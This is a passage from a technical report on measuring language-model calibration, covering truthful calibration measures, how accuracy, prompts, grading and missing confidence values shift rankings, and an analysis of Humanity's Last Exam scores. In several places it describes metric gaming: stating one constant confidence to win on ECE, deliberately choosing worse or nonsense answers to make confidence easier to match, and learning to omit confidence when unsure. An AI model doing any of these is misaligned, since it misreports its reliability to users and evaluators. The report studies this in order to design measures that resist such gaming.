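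| Training | Maths: ECE | Maths: Brier score | Maths: AUROC | General: ECE | General: Brier score | General: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.332 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.452 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.173 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.292 | 0.612 |
| RLCR only | 0.145 | 0.144 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.311 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.128 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.232 | 0.713 |

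On mathematics, the gains clearly exceed what a model could achieve by stating the same confidence for every answer. Stating a constant confidence equal to the accuracy on each benchmark would give an average Brier score of about 0.19. That would account for almost three quarters of RLCR's improvement, from 0.332 to 0.144, but it leaves more unexplained than on HotpotQA. Adding CalibSFT lowered the score further and raised AUROC, so the model's stated confidence better separated correct answers from incorrect ones, as well as matching accuracy more closely. Accuracy also rose slightly, from 65.3% to 67.2%.

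CalibSFT on its own was less reliable outside mathematics. It nearly halved ECE on the general benchmarks but lowered AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612. It also made the model badly underconfident on easy arithmetic problems, where accuracy was 94.6% but ECE rose from 0.034 to 0.306. This was probably because the balanced examples contained far more low confidence targets than are appropriate for such easy problems.

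The added stage improved average ECE, Brier score and AUROC for all five reward methods that Wang and colleagues tried, though some of the gains were small. With one method, C3RL, ECE on the general benchmarks fell from 0.480 to 0.174, but AUROC rose only from 0.622 to 0.630. Most of that improvement came from stated confidence matching accuracy more closely, and the model became only slightly better at giving correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones.

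ECE and the Brier score can also favour a model whose confidence is less informative, as they did on DROP, a reading test that is fairly easy for the model. DCPO, another of the five methods, rewards confidence for being close to a smoothed measure of accuracy. Without CalibSFT, the DCPO-trained model's confidence clustered around its accuracy of 83.5%, giving an ECE of 0.023 and an AUROC of 0.59. Adding CalibSFT raised AUROC to 0.76, but ECE worsened to 0.136 and the Brier score went from 0.133 to 0.165.

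## Calibration measures that do not reward misreporting

ECE can give an honest model a worse score than one that states the same average value for every answer. A developer who picks or trains models by ECE therefore favours less honest reporting, if only slightly. Since 2024, theorists have been looking for calibration measures without this flaw.

### Three requirements

Hartline and colleagues ask three things of a calibration measure:

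- **Completeness:** if a model is calibrated, its expected error goes to zero as the number of questions grows.
- **Soundness:** if a model is miscalibrated, its expected error doesn't go to zero, however many questions there are.
- **Truthfulness:** on a test of any size, no other reports have a lower expected error than the true probabilities.

A measure can easily meet some of these requirements and fail the rest. Haghtalab and colleagues point out that a measure that always equals zero is perfectly truthful but gives no information about the forecasts.

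The Brier score is truthful because it is a proper scoring rule, and it is also sound. But it isn't complete, because it includes the uncertainty of the outcomes. Model A from the 100-question example is perfectly calibrated, yet its expected Brier score is 0.15 whether it answers 100 questions or a million. The miscalibrated model C gets a better Brier score than the calibrated model B, so the score alone can't show whether a model is calibrated.

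A simpler measure sums confidence minus outcome over all answers, squares the total and divides by $n^2$. It is complete and truthful but not sound. A model that stated 0.3 on the easy questions and 0.9 on the hard ones would have an average confidence of 0.6, equal to its accuracy, so its errors would cancel.

| Measure | Complete | Sound | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, one bin per value | No | Yes | No |
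| ECE, with more bins on larger tests | Yes | Yes | No |
| Smooth calibration error | Yes | Yes | No |
| Brier score | No | Yes | Yes |
| Squared total error, one bin | Yes | No | Yes |
| Averaged two-bin error | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The averaged two-bin error

The measure in the last row is the one that Hartline and colleagues constructed. It takes four steps:

1. Draw a cut-off $c$ at random between 0 and 1. Answers with a confidence below $c$ go in one bin and the rest go in the other.
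2. In each bin, add up confidence minus outcome.
3. Square the two sums, add the squares and divide by $n^2$.
4. Average the result over all possible cut-offs.

With $q_i$ as the stated confidence and $y_i$ as the outcome, the formula is

$$\text{ATB} = \mathbb{E}_c\left[\frac{1}{n^2}\Bigl(\sum_{i:\,q_i<c}(q_i-y_i)\Bigr)^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\Bigl(\sum_{i:\,q_i\ge c}(q_i-y_i)\Bigr)^2\right]$$

The bins change only when the cut-off passes a stated value, so instead of drawing random cut-offs, a program can sort the answers by confidence and weight each possible split by the distance between neighbouring values.

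In the earlier example, a model has a 0.25 chance of answering one question correctly and a 0.75 chance of answering another correctly. Suppose it states those probabilities and gets both answers wrong. Half of all cut-offs fall between 0.25 and 0.75 and put the answers in separate bins, which gives $0.25^2 + 0.75^2 = 0.625$. The other half put both answers in one bin, which gives $(0.25 + 0.75)^2 = 1$. The average is 0.8125, and dividing by $n^2 = 4$ gives 0.203.

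| Correct answers | Probability | Constant 0.5 | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3/16 | 0.25 | 0.203 |
| Both | 3/16 | 0.25 | 0.203 |
| Only the likelier one | 9/16 | 0 | 0.016 |
| Only the less likely one | 1/16 | 0 | 0.141 |
| Expected error | | 0.094 | 0.094 |

With ECE and the smooth calibration error, the constant does at least as well as the honest model in every row. With this measure, the honest model does better in two rows, and both have the same expected error.

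### Why no other report does better

Let $p_i$ be the true probability that answer $i$ is correct. Within a bin $B$, the total error splits into a part that the model controls and a part that is luck:

$$\sum_{i\in B}(q_i-y_i)=\sum_{i\in B}(q_i-p_i)-\sum_{i\in B}(y_i-p_i)$$

The luck averages zero, so when one squares this and takes the expected value, the cross term disappears. If the outcomes are independent, the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. The expected square is therefore

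$$\Bigl(\sum_{i\in B}(q_i-p_i)\Bigr)^2+\sum_{i\in B}p_i(1-p_i)$$

Adding up the bins and dividing by $n^2$ gives the expected error:

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{B}\Bigl(\sum_{i\in B}(q_i-p_i)\Bigr)^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i(1-p_i)$$

The second term includes every answer exactly once, however the bins divide them, so the model's stated confidence can't change it. The first term can't be negative, and honest reports make it zero.

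Ordinary binned ECE lacks this property even in its squared form, because it divides each bin's squared sum by the number of answers in the bin. When reports are honest, each bin adds its average $p(1-p)$, divided by $n$, to the expected error, however few answers it holds, so filling fewer bins lowers the total. Model A fills two bins and has an expected squared error of $(0.09+0.21)/100 = 0.003$. Model B fills one bin and has an expected squared error of 0.0015. Without the division by bin size, the expected squared error is 0.0015 for both models.

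The proof holds for any binning method that depends only on the stated values. It doesn't cover methods that also use the outcomes, such as the one by Roelofs and colleagues that adds bins until accuracy would fall from one bin to the next.

Independence between answers matters too. Suppose two answers are either both right or both wrong, with equal probability. The honest report is 0.5 for each, which scores 0.25 in either case. Stating 0.25 and 0.75 instead scores 0.203, as the first two rows of the table show. A language model's answers can be linked in this way if a test asks several questions about the same fact, so an evaluator should keep only one question about each fact.

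A calibration measure can be truthful even if its error sometimes rises as forecasts get closer to the true probabilities. Truthfulness requires only that no forecasts have a lower expected error than the true probabilities do. Hartline and colleagues give the example of outcomes that alternate between 0 and 1. Always forecasting 0.5 is calibrated, and so are perfect forecasts of 0 and 1. Forecasts that alternate between 0.25 and 0.75 are closer to the truth than 0.5 but miscalibrated, so a sound measure must penalize them. The averaged two-bin error for these forecasts is 0.016, compared with zero for the other two.

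The result holds for tests that reveal no outcomes to the model until the end. Gokul and colleagues proved that no measure can meet all three requirements exactly if the test reveals outcomes along the way.

### What happens to a constant

On a fixed set of 50 easy and 50 hard questions, models A and B have the same expected error. Their expected errors differ when an evaluator draws the questions at random, because the share of easy questions then varies and model B's constant confidence doesn't change with it. For a calibrated model, the expected averaged two-bin error is then exactly its expected Brier score divided by the number of questions. With 100 questions, that is $0.15/100 = 0.0015$ for model A and $0.24/100 = 0.0024$ for model B.

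| Questions drawn at random | Model A (honest) | Model B (always 0.6) | Model C (overconfident) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0015 | 0.0024 | 0.057 |
| 10,000 | 0.000015 | 0.000024 | 0.055 |

The measure separates model C from the other two. Hartline and colleagues prove that a calibrated model scores at most $1/n$ on at least three quarters of tests with $n$ questions. For 100 questions the limit is 0.01, and model C scores far above it. They also show that, up to a constant factor, no measure can detect smaller amounts of miscalibration from the same number of answers.

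However, the averaged two-bin error differs only slightly between models A and B, and the difference shrinks as the test grows. Random variation in the scores shrinks at the same rate, so a longer test doesn't help. A rough calculation suggests that model B would score better than model A on about 45% of tests of any reasonable length. With the Brier score, model B would do better on fewer than one in 1,000 tests of 100 questions. The averaged two-bin error removes the reward for hiding information, but its penalty for hiding it is too small to notice. It can replace ECE as a test of calibration but isn't a substitute for a proper scoring rule.

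It can also miss errors at stated values that are close together, because the random cut-off rarely falls between them and the errors can still cancel. In the earlier example with 200 answers, a model was always right when it stated 0.90 but only 85% of the time when it stated 0.95. A cut-off separates these values with probability 0.05, and the averaged two-bin error is 0.00025. That is less than the 0.00034 or so that an honest model stating the same values would get on average from chance alone. This weakness matters for language models because saturated models put most of their answers in this part of the scale.

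### The version with equal-count bins

Hartline and colleagues also describe a truthful measure that is closer to ordinary ECE. The evaluator sorts the $n$ answers by confidence, breaking ties at random, and divides them into about $n^{1/3}$ bins of equal size, or ten bins for 1,000 answers. As before, the evaluator then adds up confidence minus outcome in each bin, squares the sums, adds the squares and divides by $n^2$. Multiplying the result by the number of bins keeps it from shrinking as more bins are used.

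Because the bins are all the same size, dividing by bin size would only rescale the total. The squared version of ECE with equal-count bins is therefore already truthful, as long as the evaluator breaks ties at random and doesn't take the square root at the end. Many evaluators could adopt it by changing a line or two of code. Unlike a random cut-off, these bins can separate 0.90 from 0.95 if enough answers have each value.

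Another measure avoids bins but still gives models an incentive to misreport their confidence. *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2025) compares the benefit a user expects from a model's predictions with the benefit the user gets, over the range of predictions where the two differ most. If the benefit is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected benefit is the model's confidence. The widest range includes every answer, so the error is at least the gap between average confidence and accuracy. A model that states its average confidence for every answer gets exactly this minimum, as it does with ECE.

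### When the model chooses the answer

So far, we have assumed that the true probabilities are fixed. But a model chooses its answers, and as the previous section showed, it can make its confidence easier to get right by choosing a worse answer. Lu and colleagues show that truthful calibration measures can also reward this. Suppose that on each of 100 questions with ten options, one option has a 0.5 chance of being correct and another has a 0.1 chance. If the model chooses the first option and states 0.5, its expected error is $0.25/100 = 0.0025$. If it chooses the second and states 0.1, its expected error is 0.0009, which is lower because the outcome is less uncertain.

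Their remedy is to add the share of wrong answers, divided by $n$:

$$\text{corrected error} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{B}\Bigl(\sum_{i\in B}(q_i-y_i)\Bigr)^2+\frac{1-a}{n}$$

Here $a$ is the model's accuracy on the test. For an honest model, an answer with probability $p$ of being correct now adds $p(1-p)+(1-p) = 1-p^2$ to the expected error, before dividing by $n^2$. This falls as $p$ rises, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true probability. In the example, the better option has an expected error of 0.0075 and the worse one 0.0099. The added term is at most $1/n$, so the measure remains complete and sound.

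The formula closely resembles the RLCR reward from the previous section, whose expected value for an honest model is $p^2$. The correction therefore also reverses the ranking of model A and model D, where model D is the one that gave nonsense answers to hard questions with a confidence of 0. It raises model A's expected error from 0.0015 to 0.0055 and model D's from 0.00045 to 0.00595. Model D still passes as calibrated, since its error also approaches zero as the test grows, but it no longer gains anything by failing on purpose.

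### Ranking models by how informative they are

Lu and colleagues also prove that truthful measures respect an ordering called Blackwell dominance. Among calibrated forecasters, this is the refinement ordering that DeGroot and Fienberg used. Model A therefore dominates model B, because a fixed rule can turn A's predictions into B's. Equivalently, A's predictions are at least as useful as B's for any decision.

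By the theorem, if calibrated model A dominates calibrated model B, A's expected error under a truthful measure is no higher than B's. To see why, suppose that someone knows only A's predictions. Because A is calibrated, its predictions are the true probabilities given what this person knows. B's predictions add no information, so they are another set of reports, and under a truthful measure no reports have a lower expected error than the true probabilities.

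The theorem applies only when both models are calibrated, or close to it. Model C sorts questions as well as model A and so gives a user more information than model B, but its expected error is more than 20 times model B's. Lu and colleagues warn that language models trained with human feedback and similar methods may be too poorly calibrated for the ranking guarantee to hold.

They tested the idea on image classifiers. Earlier researchers had noticed that more accurate classifiers could look better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins. Lu and colleagues trained nine classifiers to sort photographs into 100 categories and saved a version after each pass through the training data. They applied temperature scaling to every version and tested each one on 5,000 images. They also repeated the training 40 times for one of the nine, a small network called MobileNetV3, using between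 2.5% and 100% of the data.

The table shows the rank correlation between calibration error and the share of images classified wrongly. A value of 1 means the versions rank in the same order on both measures, and −1 means the orders are opposite.

| Measure | One network: 2,000 bins | 20 bins | 5 bins | All nine: 2,000 bins | 20 bins | 5 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ECE | 0.97 | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
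| Squared confidence error, uncorrected | 0.97 | 0.05 | −0.12 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Corrected confidence error | 0.998 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.999 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Truthful error over all categories | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Within the single network, ordinary ECE ranks the more accurate versions as better calibrated with 2,000 bins, but tends to rank them as worse with five. The corrected confidence error still tends to rank them as better with five bins, although its correlation drops to 0.27. The error in the last row, which checks the probabilities for all 100 categories, not just the chosen one, hardly changes between 20 bins and five. Across the nine classifiers, no measure reverses its ranking.

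The untruthfulness of the measures, which Lu and colleagues blame for the reversal, is only part of the explanation. With 2,000 bins for 5,000 images, each bin holds an average of 2.5 images, so much of ECE is probably sampling error. This error is smaller when a classifier is nearly always confident and correct, which makes ECE follow accuracy. With five bins, sampling error matters much less, and ECE comes closer to measuring the remaining miscalibration, which there is no reason to expect to follow accuracy. The corrected error also has an advantage in this comparison because it includes the share of wrong answers. Removing that term gives the uncorrected squared error, which reverses just as ECE does.

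The steadiest measure requires a probability for every possible answer, which makes it the hardest to use with stated confidence. An evaluator could ask a model for these probabilities on a multiple-choice test, but not on open questions.

### No use on language models so far

As of December 2026, no published evaluation of language models appears to use the averaged two-bin error or the corrected confidence error. Recent papers, including those by Wang and colleagues and ffrench-Constant and colleagues, still use older measures. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026), for example, reports ECE, a smoothed ECE, the Brier score and AUROC.

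A truthful measure alone wouldn't solve the problem, as one result in that paper shows. On trivia questions, a method labelled PS had the lowest ECE for the open model Llama 3.1 8B. PS is probably Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts raw scores into probabilities. Its ECE was 0.013, compared with 0.113 for confidence that the model stated after reasoning. But its AUROC was 0.495 and its Brier score was 0.249, very close to what a constant 0.5 would get if half the answers were correct. If the converted scores were nearly constant, their averaged two-bin error would be about $0.013^2 \approx 0.0002$, so they would score well on this measure too.

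## How accuracy and test procedure change calibration rankings

A model's calibration score can change even if the model states the same confidence. The score depends on how many answers are correct, which varies with the questions, the prompt and the grading rule. It also depends on which answers the evaluator leaves out.

### The same confidence at two accuracies

Suppose two models state 95% confidence in every answer, but one gets 60% of its answers right and the other 90%. For a constant confidence $q$ and an accuracy $a$, the Brier score is

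$$a(1-q)^2+(1-a)q^2 = q^2+a(1-2q)$$

If $q$ is above 0.5, the last term is negative, so the Brier score improves as accuracy rises. At $q = 0.95$, each extra percentage point of accuracy lowers the Brier score by 0.009 and, until accuracy reaches 95%, lowers ECE by 0.01.

| | 60% accurate | 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Brier score | 0.363 | 0.093 |
| Brier skill score | −0.51 | −0.03 |
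| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If two models state 0.95 confidence in every answer, and the first has an accuracy of 0.6 and the second 0.9, the second looks almost calibrated. Yet neither model's confidence helps a user find errors. The skill score still favors the second model, because it compares each model with a constant equal to its accuracy, and 0.95 is much closer to 0.9 than to 0.6. Only AUROC gives both models the same score.

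A difference in accuracy alone can also change ECE when confidence varies. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers two models that differ in accuracy but have the same distribution of confidence on correct answers and the same distribution on wrong ones. Suppose confidence averages 0.95 on correct answers and 0.85 on wrong ones, and both models are overconfident in every bin. At 60% accuracy, average confidence is 0.91 and ECE is 0.31. At 80% accuracy, average confidence is 0.93 and ECE is 0.13. AUROC is the same for both models.

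The more accurate model's better score is justified in one sense. If two models both state 95% confidence, the one that is right 90% of the time is better calibrated, and misleads users less, than the one that is right 60% of the time. But the better score doesn't show that the more accurate model is better at judging its own answers.

### Three ways to match accuracy

Yang and colleagues compared pairs of open models on five sets of questions. Some pairs were a small and a large version of the same model, and others were one model with more or less reasoning. Over 40 comparisons, the accuracy gap and the ECE gap had a correlation of −0.67, so the further one model was ahead in accuracy, the lower its ECE tended to be relative to the other's. The formulas above predict this, but the correlation can't show how much of the ECE difference comes from accuracy alone, because more accurate models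 might also be better at stating their confidence.

To separate the two, Yang and colleagues match the models' accuracy in three ways:

- **Same outcomes:** they keep only questions that both models got right or both got wrong. This typically kept 78% of the questions.
- **Reweighting:** they count the stronger model's correct answers less and its wrong answers more, until its weighted accuracy equals the weaker model's.
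- **Shared candidates:** each model rates both models' answers to every question.

The table shows results for the stated confidence of two versions of Qwen2.5 on trivia questions. The smaller one was right 41.4% of the time and the larger one 71.7%. To match the smaller model's accuracy, reweighting counts each of the larger model's correct answers 0.58 times and each wrong one 2.07 times.

| Comparison | ECE, 7 billion parameters | ECE, 72 billion parameters |
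|---|---|---|
| No matching | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Same outcomes | 0.270 | 0.276 |
| Reweighting | 0.328 | 0.400 |
| Shared candidates | 0.284 | 0.186 |

The larger model scores clearly better than the smaller one without matching, clearly worse after reweighting, and about the same on questions where both had the same outcome. Its unmatched Brier score, 0.205, is about what it would have got by stating 71.7% confidence on every question.

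Yang and colleagues made 720 such comparisons, using three kinds of confidence and both ECE and the Brier score. Matching reversed the ranking in 265 of them, or 37%. Some of these were near-ties whose order could have changed by chance, but 122 of the reversals held up in at least 95% of resamples of the questions. Reversals were much more common when the models' accuracy differed by more than 10 percentage points, but didn't become steadily more common beyond that.

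### What matching does to an honest model

These reversals don't prove the unmatched rankings wrong, because matching on outcomes can make a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated. Model A from the 100-question example states 0.9 on easy questions and 0.3 on hard ones, and its accuracy matches its stated confidence in both groups. Suppose an evaluator compares it with a model that is 30% accurate and always states 0.3. To lower model A's accuracy from 60% to 30%, the evaluator halves the weight of its correct answers and multiplies the weight of its wrong ones by 1.75. Model A's weighted accuracy is now 72% where it states 0.9 and 11% where it states 0.3, so its ECE rises from 0 to 0.19.

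The constant model still has an ECE of zero and ranks above model A, although its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Model A still has the better Brier score after reweighting, 0.165 to the constant model's 0.21, so ECE alone is not enough to compare reweighted results.

Keeping only the questions that both models get right or both get wrong causes a similar distortion. Suppose two copies of model A make their errors independently. Among the questions that remain, each copy is right on 99% of the easy ones instead of 90%, and on 16% of the hard ones instead of 30%. Each copy's ECE rises from 0 to 0.11.

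Researchers who evaluate forecasts know this problem well. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that even the most skilful forecasts can look bad if evaluators examine only cases where something extreme happened. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) finds that simply separating forecasts by outcome biases the evaluation. Evaluators can safely group cases by forecast instead.

Reweighting also assumes that the stronger model would be about as confident in any additional errors as it is in its current ones. That seems doubtful, since its current errors are probably on the hardest questions.

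Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, shows how much depends on the way an evaluator matches accuracy. On multiple-choice questions, the token probabilities of seven open models had an AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in 16 African languages, where the models were also less accurate. Grimbly adjusted the English results in several ways:

| Adjustment to the English results | Effect on the AUROC gap |
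|---|---|
| Discard correct answers at random until accuracy matches | None expected |
| Keep only the hardest questions until accuracy matches | Almost disappears |
| Compare questions of equal difficulty in English | Mostly remains |

The first two adjustments reach the same accuracy but lead to opposite conclusions. Keeping the hardest questions closes the gap because the models' confidence ranks answers poorly on hard questions in English too. AUROC therefore depends on which questions are in the test, not on accuracy as such. The third adjustment, which measures difficulty by the error rates of thousands of other models, isn't conclusive either, because the models being tested were still less accurate in the African languages at almost every level of difficulty.

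Regression can also be used to adjust for accuracy. Terranova and colleagues found that higher accuracy went with lower ECE and Brier scores in their multilingual tests, but language still predicted calibration error after this adjustment.

Some users want a measure that includes accuracy. Grimbly also reports that a model could answer only 7.6% of African-language questions, starting with its most confident answers, without exceeding its English error rate. Lower accuracy and poorer ranking of answers by confidence both reduce this share, and someone deciding whether to deploy the model needs to know their combined effect. Relabelling the confidence values without changing their order doesn't raise the share.

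### The prompt and the grading rule

Researchers often ask whether a model's stated confidence is better than its token confidence, which they calculate from the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) found that the result of this comparison can depend on the text placed before the answer when those probabilities are measured. The study tested five open models on four sets of questions and kept every answer, stated confidence and grade fixed.

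Token confidence averaged 0.149 and had an AUROC of 0.568 when the answer followed only the question. It averaged 0.732 and had an AUROC of 0.757 when the answer followed the prompt that had originally asked for a guess and a probability. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, which is higher than token confidence's in the first setup but lower than in the second.

Token confidence had nearly the same average ECE in both cases, 0.309 and 0.308, even though its errors had switched from mostly underconfidence to overconfidence. For individual combinations of model and question set, the ECE gap between stated and token confidence changed by 0.287 on average, almost as much as the original gap of 0.304. The method with the lower ECE changed in eight of the 20 combinations.

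The higher token confidence was usually better calibrated when the models got more than half the questions right, but the lower one was always better calibrated when they got fewer than half right.

Most of the shift came from the instruction. Asking for a short guess, without mentioning confidence, was enough to erase stated confidence's lead in AUROC. Reporting only that the prompt "didn't ask for confidence" therefore doesn't describe the test well enough for others to repeat it.

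The grading rule can change a ranking by changing accuracy. When Kim and Kang required an exact match with a reference answer, accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points. Token confidence read after the bare question had been too low, so this change always moved the ECE gap in its favour, by 0.181 on average. The AUROC gap moved by only 0.033.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* reports a more extreme case from its own tests. Its grader looked for the correct letter at the start of the response or of its last line. When the prompt asked five models to reason first, they often put the letter in the middle of a sentence, and the grader gave them accuracies of 10% to 20%. Regrading the same responses with a rule that searched for a standalone letter gave accuracies of 47% to 71%. If a model always stated 95% confidence, regrading that raised its accuracy from 15% to 60% would cut its ECE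 from 0.80 to 0.35.

The position of the instruction also mattered. Moving it away from the text lowered accuracy by 6 to 47 percentage points on two tasks that ask models to classify short texts.

### Confidence that ignores the answer

*Calibration Is Not Enough* found that small changes in a prompt's wording hardly affect stated confidence. Across ten versions of the instruction to answer, the stated confidence in equivalent answers had a standard deviation of about 0.01 to 0.02. The rewordings were mild, such as "provide an answer to the question" instead of "answer the question". Changing the format of the request, as Tian and colleagues did, has a much larger effect.

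This steadiness isn't necessarily a good sign, because a model that always states 95% is perfectly steady. The same paper also tests whether confidence changes when the answer's meaning does. It samples ten answers to each question and compares confidence in the most common answer with confidence in the rarest. The difference exceeded the normal variation between equivalent answers by only 0.03 on science questions and 0.07 on a set of factual ones. The measure ignores direction, though, so a model could also score well by giving worse answers higher confidence.

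Kim and Kang found something similar when they gave models the answers to rate. Confidence in a correct answer was only 0.056 higher than in another model's wrong answer to the same question, and in 46% of pairs both answers got the same number. On trivia questions, writing a correct answer in its standard form instead of a listed alternative raised confidence by 0.114, about twice that gap.

ECE and AUROC can both miss this problem. *Calibration Is Not Enough* simulates a method that bases its confidence on how hard the question is and ignores the answer. This is the "constant" mentioned earlier, though it is constant only across answers to the same question. Its ECE is 0.01 and its AUROC is 0.83. It would help a user decide which questions to check, but not which of two conflicting answers to believe.

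### Missing confidence and unanswered questions

Sometimes the evaluator's program can't read a confidence value in a model's response. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, this happened mostly with Mistral-7B and one version of the prompt. With that combination, the share of responses with a readable value ranged from 0.2% to 42% across five tests. With three other versions of the prompt, the share was at least 80% in 12 of 15 tests. When the first version was followed by a request for a percentage instead of a decimal, the lowest share rose from 0.2% to 10%.

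Evaluators often drop responses without a readable confidence, which can make the score look better than it should if those responses are less accurate than the rest. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 80% confidence for 70 answers, of which 56 are correct, and gives no readable confidence for the other 30, of which 4 are correct.

| Treatment of the 30 missing values | ECE | Brier score |
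|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0 | 0.160 |
| Counted as 0% | 0.04 | 0.152 |
| Counted as 50% | 0.11 | 0.187 |
| Counted as 100% | 0.26 | 0.372 |

The model looks perfectly calibrated if the evaluator drops the missing confidence values, but badly overconfident if the evaluator counts them as 100%, as Humanity's Last Exam does. None of these rules is neutral. For example, a model trained with missing values dropped could learn to leave out its confidence whenever it was unsure.

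*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* excludes a test from its ECE averages if fewer than 80% of the values are readable, because the readable answers may not be typical. This keeps unreliable scores out of the averages but also hides the tests on which the model failed to state a confidence, so the excluded tests should be listed next to the averages.

When some confidence values are missing, bounds can show whether they could change the result. Xi and colleagues could read Qwen3-14B's stated confidence for only 72.3% of its answers on one set of factual questions. ECE on those answers was 0.436, compared with 0.078 for a probe of the model's internal activations, which scored every answer. Even if the missing values had matched accuracy exactly, stated confidence would have had an ECE of roughly $0.723 \times 0.436 \approx 0.32$. The probe would therefore still have had the lower ECE, though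 the size of the difference is uncertain. In a similar check on the seven small models described earlier, Cacioli counted unreadable responses as near-maximum confidence, which raised the average share of such responses only from 91.7% to 92.7%.

Dropping responses separately for each model means that the models are compared on different questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* avoids this by keeping only questions that every model answered successfully. This makes the comparison fairer, but one unreliable model's failures can eliminate questions for all the others. The study also dropped 54 responses that hedged with phrases such as "I'm not sure", though a test of confidence may matter most in these cases.

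Models can also decline to answer. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MSQA*, tested 21 models on questions about local cultures in 11 languages:

| | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No definite answer | 38.8% | 1.7% |
| Wrong answers | 21.7% | 43.2% |
| Accuracy on all questions | 39.5% | 55.1% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 64.5% | 56.1% |

If both models stated 90% on every attempt, the ECE on attempted questions would be about 0.26 for Claude and 0.34 for the other model. Claude would look better calibrated only because it attempted fewer questions. Declining can be valuable, and Claude gave half as many wrong answers as the other model. But the score for its attempts doesn't show how many correct answers a user missed because Claude declined.

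### Which control fits which problem

An evaluator who wants to compare models needs a separate control for each of these problems.

| What differs | Useful control | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Report accuracy and AUROC beside ECE and the Brier score; use matched scores as a second check | Whether a reversal comes from the models or from the matching |
| Difficulty of the questions | Give every model the same questions and compare results at each level of difficulty | Whether a question is equally hard for each model |
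| Prompt | Publish the full prompt and repeat the test with several others | How the model would respond to untested prompts |
| Grading rule | Save the responses and regrade them under a second rule | Which rule is right when reference answers are faulty |
| Unreadable confidence | Report the share missing and score it under several rules | What the model would have stated |
| Declined questions | Report results for all questions and for attempted ones | How a user values a missing answer compared with a wrong one |

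Evaluators should also deal with missing values before they match accuracy, because dropping responses changes the accuracy they are trying to match. In the example with 30 missing values, dropping those responses raises the model's accuracy from 60% to 80%.

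## What published evaluations report and how far gaming undermines them

Many published evaluations report only accuracy and one calibration score. Readers can't tell from these whether a good score means that the model states lower confidence when it is wrong or only that its average confidence is close to its accuracy. They can gauge how much this matters by calculating what a model would have scored on the same benchmarks if it had stated the same confidence for every answer.

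### Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam

Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam (Phan and colleagues) with the Center for AI Safety. Its public leaderboard for the exam ranks models by accuracy and also lists the squared version of calibration error. The UK government's evaluation library reports the same two numbers in its version of the exam.

Scale AI explains that a well-calibrated model's average confidence should be similar to its accuracy. A model can meet that condition by stating the same confidence for every answer. If a model with 46% accuracy always stated 46%, its calibration error would be zero with a single bin, or about 5% if the scoring program split the tied answers into bins of 100 answers. The lowest calibration error on the leaderboard is 20%, for a model with 46.5% accuracy. A model with the same accuracy that always stated 66.5% would get the same error.

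The leaderboard doesn't give Brier scores, but the errors it publishes set a lower limit on them. Within any bin, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome is at least the square of the average difference, so the Brier score is at least the square of the published error. The table gives this lower limit for five models whose results on the exam by Phan and colleagues were public in May 2026.

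| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Lowest possible Brier score | Brier score of a constant equal to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% | 0.260 | 0.249 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 0.144 | 0.247 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50% | 0.250 | 0.241 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | 0.221 | 0.231 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 0.449 | 0.184 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, Muse Spark and Kimi K2.5 must have worse Brier scores than the constant, however well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The same is true of at least 44 of the 53 models with a calibration error on the full leaderboard. GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 could have scored better or worse than the constant, and we can't tell which because the published numbers can only prove that a model did worse.

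Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam also counts towards a safety ranking, the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index. According to the centre's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the index averages this error with the results of five other tests, including ones for deception and resistance to jailbreaks, and lower scores indicate safer models. If the error enters the average as a plain percentage, a developer who cut it from 50% to 5% by having the model always state the same confidence would improve the index by 7.5 points without making the model any safer.

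Errors in the exam's reference answers affect the ranking too. *HLE-Verified* (2026) compares results before and after the exam was corrected. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 40.4% to 48.2%, and its calibration error fell from 56% to 49%. On the revised questions alone, accuracy rose by 30 percentage points and calibration error fell by 29. If a model were overconfident everywhere and its stated confidence didn't change, its calibration error would fall by about as much as its accuracy rose.

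### The same habit on a hard test and an easy one

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, its calibration error on the exam was far lower than that of earlier models. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) checked whether o3 was really better at judging whether its answers were right. They replaced each model's stated confidence with random numbers between 0 and 100, and also tested the models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. These models are now old, but the same comparison is still useful for evaluating newer ones.

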